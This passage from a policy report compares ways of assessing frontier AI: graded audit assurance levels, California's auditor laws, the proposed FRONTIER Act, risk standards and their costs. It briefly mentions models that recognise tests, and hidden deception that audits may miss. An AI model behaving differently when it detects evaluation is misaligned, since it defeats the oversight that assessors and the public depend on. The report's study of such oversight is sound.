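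Different assessments of frontier AI are likely to fail for several of the same reasons. Graders read the same company documents, and a model that recognises one laboratory's test may recognise another's. The science of testing is also immature, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes how hard it still is to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. If two laboratories use the same flawed method, their agreement is weak evidence about the model.

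### Which gaps close

The table applies this reasoning to two gaps under each of the four points of comparison.

| Point | Gap | Effect of combining | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A company's framework leaves out a major risk | Closes the gap for signatories of the European Code's safety chapter | They must all assess the same four risks |
| Scope | Harm builds up across many companies' models | Leaves it open | Most instruments examine one model or company at a time |
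| Timing | Each assessment covers only part of a model's life | Narrows it | Together they run from training to incidents after release, but duties during internal use are light |
| Timing | Someone finds a weakness in a released model | Leaves it open in the United States | There is still no set procedure, as the Fable case showed |
| Evidence | Only the company has tested what its model can do | Closes it where outsiders have enough access | They can test the model with their own methods |
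| Evidence | The model recognises tests | Leaves it mostly open | The problem affects every tester, although records of ordinary use can help |
| Accountability | A company breaks a voluntary promise | Narrows it | Some laws now carry penalties, but vague promises are hard to enforce |
| Accountability | Nobody outside the company can stop a dangerous release | Narrows it | The EU can restrict a model, while the American state laws rely on penalties afterwards |

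Both closed gaps could reopen, because a company can leave the Code or refuse a tester access. The main proposals for reform are meant to make outside assessment deeper, more regular or harder to refuse.

### Audits with graded levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors examine a whole company, using confidential information, instead of testing one model. They warn that an audit can be right about what it examined and still give a false picture of the company. This can happen in four ways:

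- The auditor examines the main public product and misses a riskier model that only staff use.
- The company changes a filter or gives the model a new tool after the audit.
- Each part of a system is safe alone, but the parts are dangerous together. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat might still cause harm when other software links many of its actions.
- The company protects its public service well but leaves the computers that store its model weights exposed.

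Several auditors can make the same mistake. The Hugging Face breach involved an unreleased model in a test environment, so any number of checks on OpenAI's public products could have missed the problem.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Length and access | What it can find | What it can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
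| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a model and limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Hidden systems and abilities that are hard to draw out | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months; internal safety documents, samples of test records and staff interviews | Careless practices and selective reporting of results | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
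| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine any concern | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Highly sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and several audit teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Unknown ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

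Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they estimated that AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if companies and governments invested heavily. Apollo's four-month assessment at OpenAI is about as long as an AAL-2 audit, but it focuses on one danger.

The levels directly address shared errors. At AAL-1, auditors largely accept what the company tells them, so three such audits could all repeat the same false statement. At AAL-2, auditors reproduce some of the company's tests and check that the model they examined is the one the public uses. AAL-4 requires several teams with "no shared dependencies", which would remove the common cause in the worked example.

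Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse when the company makes an important change. Automated monitoring would check for changes in a model's behaviour, a new release would trigger a review, and auditors would examine things that change more slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year. This would narrow the timing gap, although experts have not agreed on how large a change must be to count as important.

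Paying for audits is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues would let companies pay for audits at the lower levels but require another source of money from AAL-3 upwards. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units in which companies charge for AI use, and that OpenAI paid for them. The tokens alone cost an amount within the estimated range for an entire AAL-1 audit, so the estimates may be too low for investigations that rely heavily on AI agents.

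Auditors also need good records. Drawing on the accounting profession, Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight starts too late without independent checks and records made at the time. If a company did not log what its agents did in July, even an auditor with full access in September may be unable to find out.

### Licensed private assessors

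California has begun to regulate who may audit AI systems. Its governor signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Neither requires a company to have an audit, but an audit can help reduce its legal liability if its AI causes harm, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026). From 2029, auditors must register if they check the controls that companies need to comply with state law. They cannot evaluate their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. Auditors can also apply for state credentials as Independent Verification Organizations. On 18 September 2026, the governor ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year.

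The link to liability gives companies a reason to buy an audit before any law requires one, but it could also encourage them to choose the easiest audit that offers legal protection. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. The paper cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. California could reduce this danger by making the legal benefit depend on the audit's depth, so that a three-week review counted for less than a year of full access.

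The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would make outside assessment compulsory. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records its referral to two committees the same day but no further action. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes two levels of assessment:

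| | Large developers | Very large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside assessment | Yearly audit of whether the company follows its framework | The same audit, plus continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |
| Main question | Did the company do what it promised? | Are its framework and safeguards good enough? |

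Checking whether a company's framework is good enough addresses the main weakness of a law that only enforces the company's own promises. The bill would also have a new Commerce Department official set minimum requirements for frameworks. But the bill's definition of adequate safety is open to dispute, because a model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to weigh, for example, faster medical research against a small chance of disaster, and the risk might fall on people who wouldn't benefit.

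A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed only on a new finding. In the Fable case, such an order would have had to state the government's reasons and the conditions for lifting it, and Anthropic could have sought a quick hearing. The government might still have chosen export controls, because the bill requires this procedure only for restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk.

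Violations of the reporting and audit rules could cost up to $1 million a day. For a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue, a 30-day violation could cost $30 million, or only 0.06% of that revenue.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, bars a company and its auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The company can pay for the audit but can't make the payment depend on the result. This does not remove the conflict of interest, because an auditor might still hope for another contract next year. The bill is also unclear about which version of the audit report the government would see. One clause calls for a redacted copy, while another requires an unredacted copy of anything the company redacts before publishing it.

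Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of independent verification, supports the bill because competing verifiers could improve their methods without waiting for Congress. It also wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. Competition could reduce shared errors if verifiers developed different tests, but could increase them if companies preferred whichever verifier asked the fewest questions and the others copied it. The result would depend heavily on how readily the government revoked licences.

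### Common standards

Another proposal is to align company frameworks with international standards for managing risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies' frameworks with standards such as ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI. It found that the frameworks and the standards could each be improved by drawing on the other.

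The standards give a clearer basis for accepting a risk because they connect test results to the likelihood and severity of harm, while a company framework may refer only to a model giving "significant" help. The standards also separate the managers responsible for risk from the people who oversee them, and require enough staff and money for the work. The company frameworks are more specific about frontier AI. They set capability thresholds, and some provide for outside testing and incident reports, which general risk standards rarely cover.

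If companies stated risk in common units, outsiders could compare them. Suppose one company accepted a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 that its model would help cause 10,000 deaths, and another accepted a chance of 1 in 100 of 5,000 deaths. The expected number of deaths each year would be:

0.001 × 10,000 = 10 for the first company

0.01 × 5,000 = 50 for the second

The second company would be accepting five times as much expected harm, but readers could miss the difference if both frameworks used the phrase "acceptable risk". However, nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably for frontier AI, and a precise number based on a guess could mislead readers more than an honest description.

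Standards also change slowly. ISO reviews each of its standards every five years. A standard published alongside Anthropic's first framework in September 2023 would not be due for review until 2028, yet the framework had reached version 3.4 by July 2026. A standard could set lasting requirements, such as justifying every threshold, and leave the tests to guidance that experts could update more often.

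Several groups are already working on such guidance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that separate efforts by companies, governments and researchers may duplicate work and create confusion about which rules apply. It lists unsolved problems and the people best placed to work on them, so that groups can divide the work.

A single standard also risks shared error. If every assessor had to use the same test for biological weapons, they could all miss the same danger. It would be safer to standardise definitions and reports while letting assessors choose their own tests. Brundage and colleagues take a similar approach, in which auditors follow a common process but can choose their methods and widen an investigation when they find something unexpected.

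### What extra assessments cost

Extra assessments can duplicate work. Three separate AAL-2 audits at $1 million each would cost a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue 0.015% of that revenue. Money is less scarce than the time of auditors and the safety staff who must answer their questions. *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion piece in the newsletter amuse on X, warns that a shortage of licensed assessors could block new companies as effectively as a ban. The FRONTIER Act would initially spare most new companies, since only very large developers would need a licensed verifier, but the bill's yearly audits could still create delays for smaller companies.

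One audit could satisfy several laws and save much of this time. But if every regulator relied on the same audit, they would all repeat its mistakes. Companies could instead prepare one set of records for all assessors, who would each also collect some evidence of their own.

Rules can also conflict. A company may have to report the same serious incident under different definitions and deadlines in Europe, California and New York. The FRONTIER Act would override the closely related state laws, which would simplify compliance but could leave a period with no working rules. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) raises this danger in a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law. She notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping the state laws in force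 until the federal system works.

As more organisations take part, it can become harder to tell who is responsible. After a disaster, the company could blame its licensed verifier, the verifier could blame a subcontractor, and the government could blame both. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this by keeping a verifier fully responsible for work it subcontracts and requiring the lead auditor to sign the yearly audit. But Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who fear huge lawsuits may refuse to examine the most dangerous systems. They suggest legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, which should not extend to careless ones.

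False reassurance may be the most serious cost. Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous, the three assessors from the earlier example examine one, and they never raise a false alarm. If all three pass it and their errors are independent, the chance that it is dangerous is:

(0.1 × 0.027) / (0.1 × 0.027 + 0.9) ≈ 0.3%

With the shared cause of error, the chance is about 1.7%. The checks still reduce the uncertainty, but someone who treated them as independent would underestimate the danger by a factor of more than five. Assessors could help by disclosing publicly which evidence they collected themselves and which they took from the company or from one another.

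### One strong regulator or voluntary checks?

Some people would prefer a single government body with the power to block a model's release. According to amuse on X, Representative Josh Gottheimer wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models and argues that private audits alone are not enough. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a system like the one used to regulate aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

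Khan does not endorse a particular system, but she questions why OpenAI's proposal relies on private assessors. Governments usually license private inspectors when there are too many products for officials to check, but only about five American companies build frontier models. Government scientists could start sooner, work with secret information and avoid depending on the companies for money. She also criticises the proposal for letting a company release its model if the government missed a deadline, because the check would be weakest when the testers were busiest.

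The worked example partly supports this view. A single regulator that missed 10% of dangers would do better than three assessors who together missed 15.5%. But a regulator needs skilled staff and independence to reach that standard, and the federal testing centre has a small budget and faces doubts about its independence. An earlier draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill implied, according to Khan, funding of about $100 million a year, ten times the centre's present budget. The money would increase the centre's capacity, but it would not shield the only body allowed to judge a model from political pressure.

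Supporters of voluntary checks worry more about slowing the industry. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that President Trump seemed unwilling to impede an industry that drives the economy and the stock market. Voluntary schemes such as the White House Accord can also take effect sooner than a law. Critics say that letting AI companies write the rules is like asking the biggest banks to prevent a financial crisis.

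Voluntary access also depends on the company's goodwill. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, two of whom believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said the employees had broken its rules on sensitive information. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious with assessors, and an assessor with no legal right to interview them can do little about it.

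The European think tank interface proposes strengthening government testing while supporting private assessors with grants and competitions. Government scientists could concentrate on weapons and hacking, where secret knowledge matters most, while private auditors examine how companies make decisions and monitor their models. The two groups would be less likely to share blind spots if each could publish its disagreements with the other.
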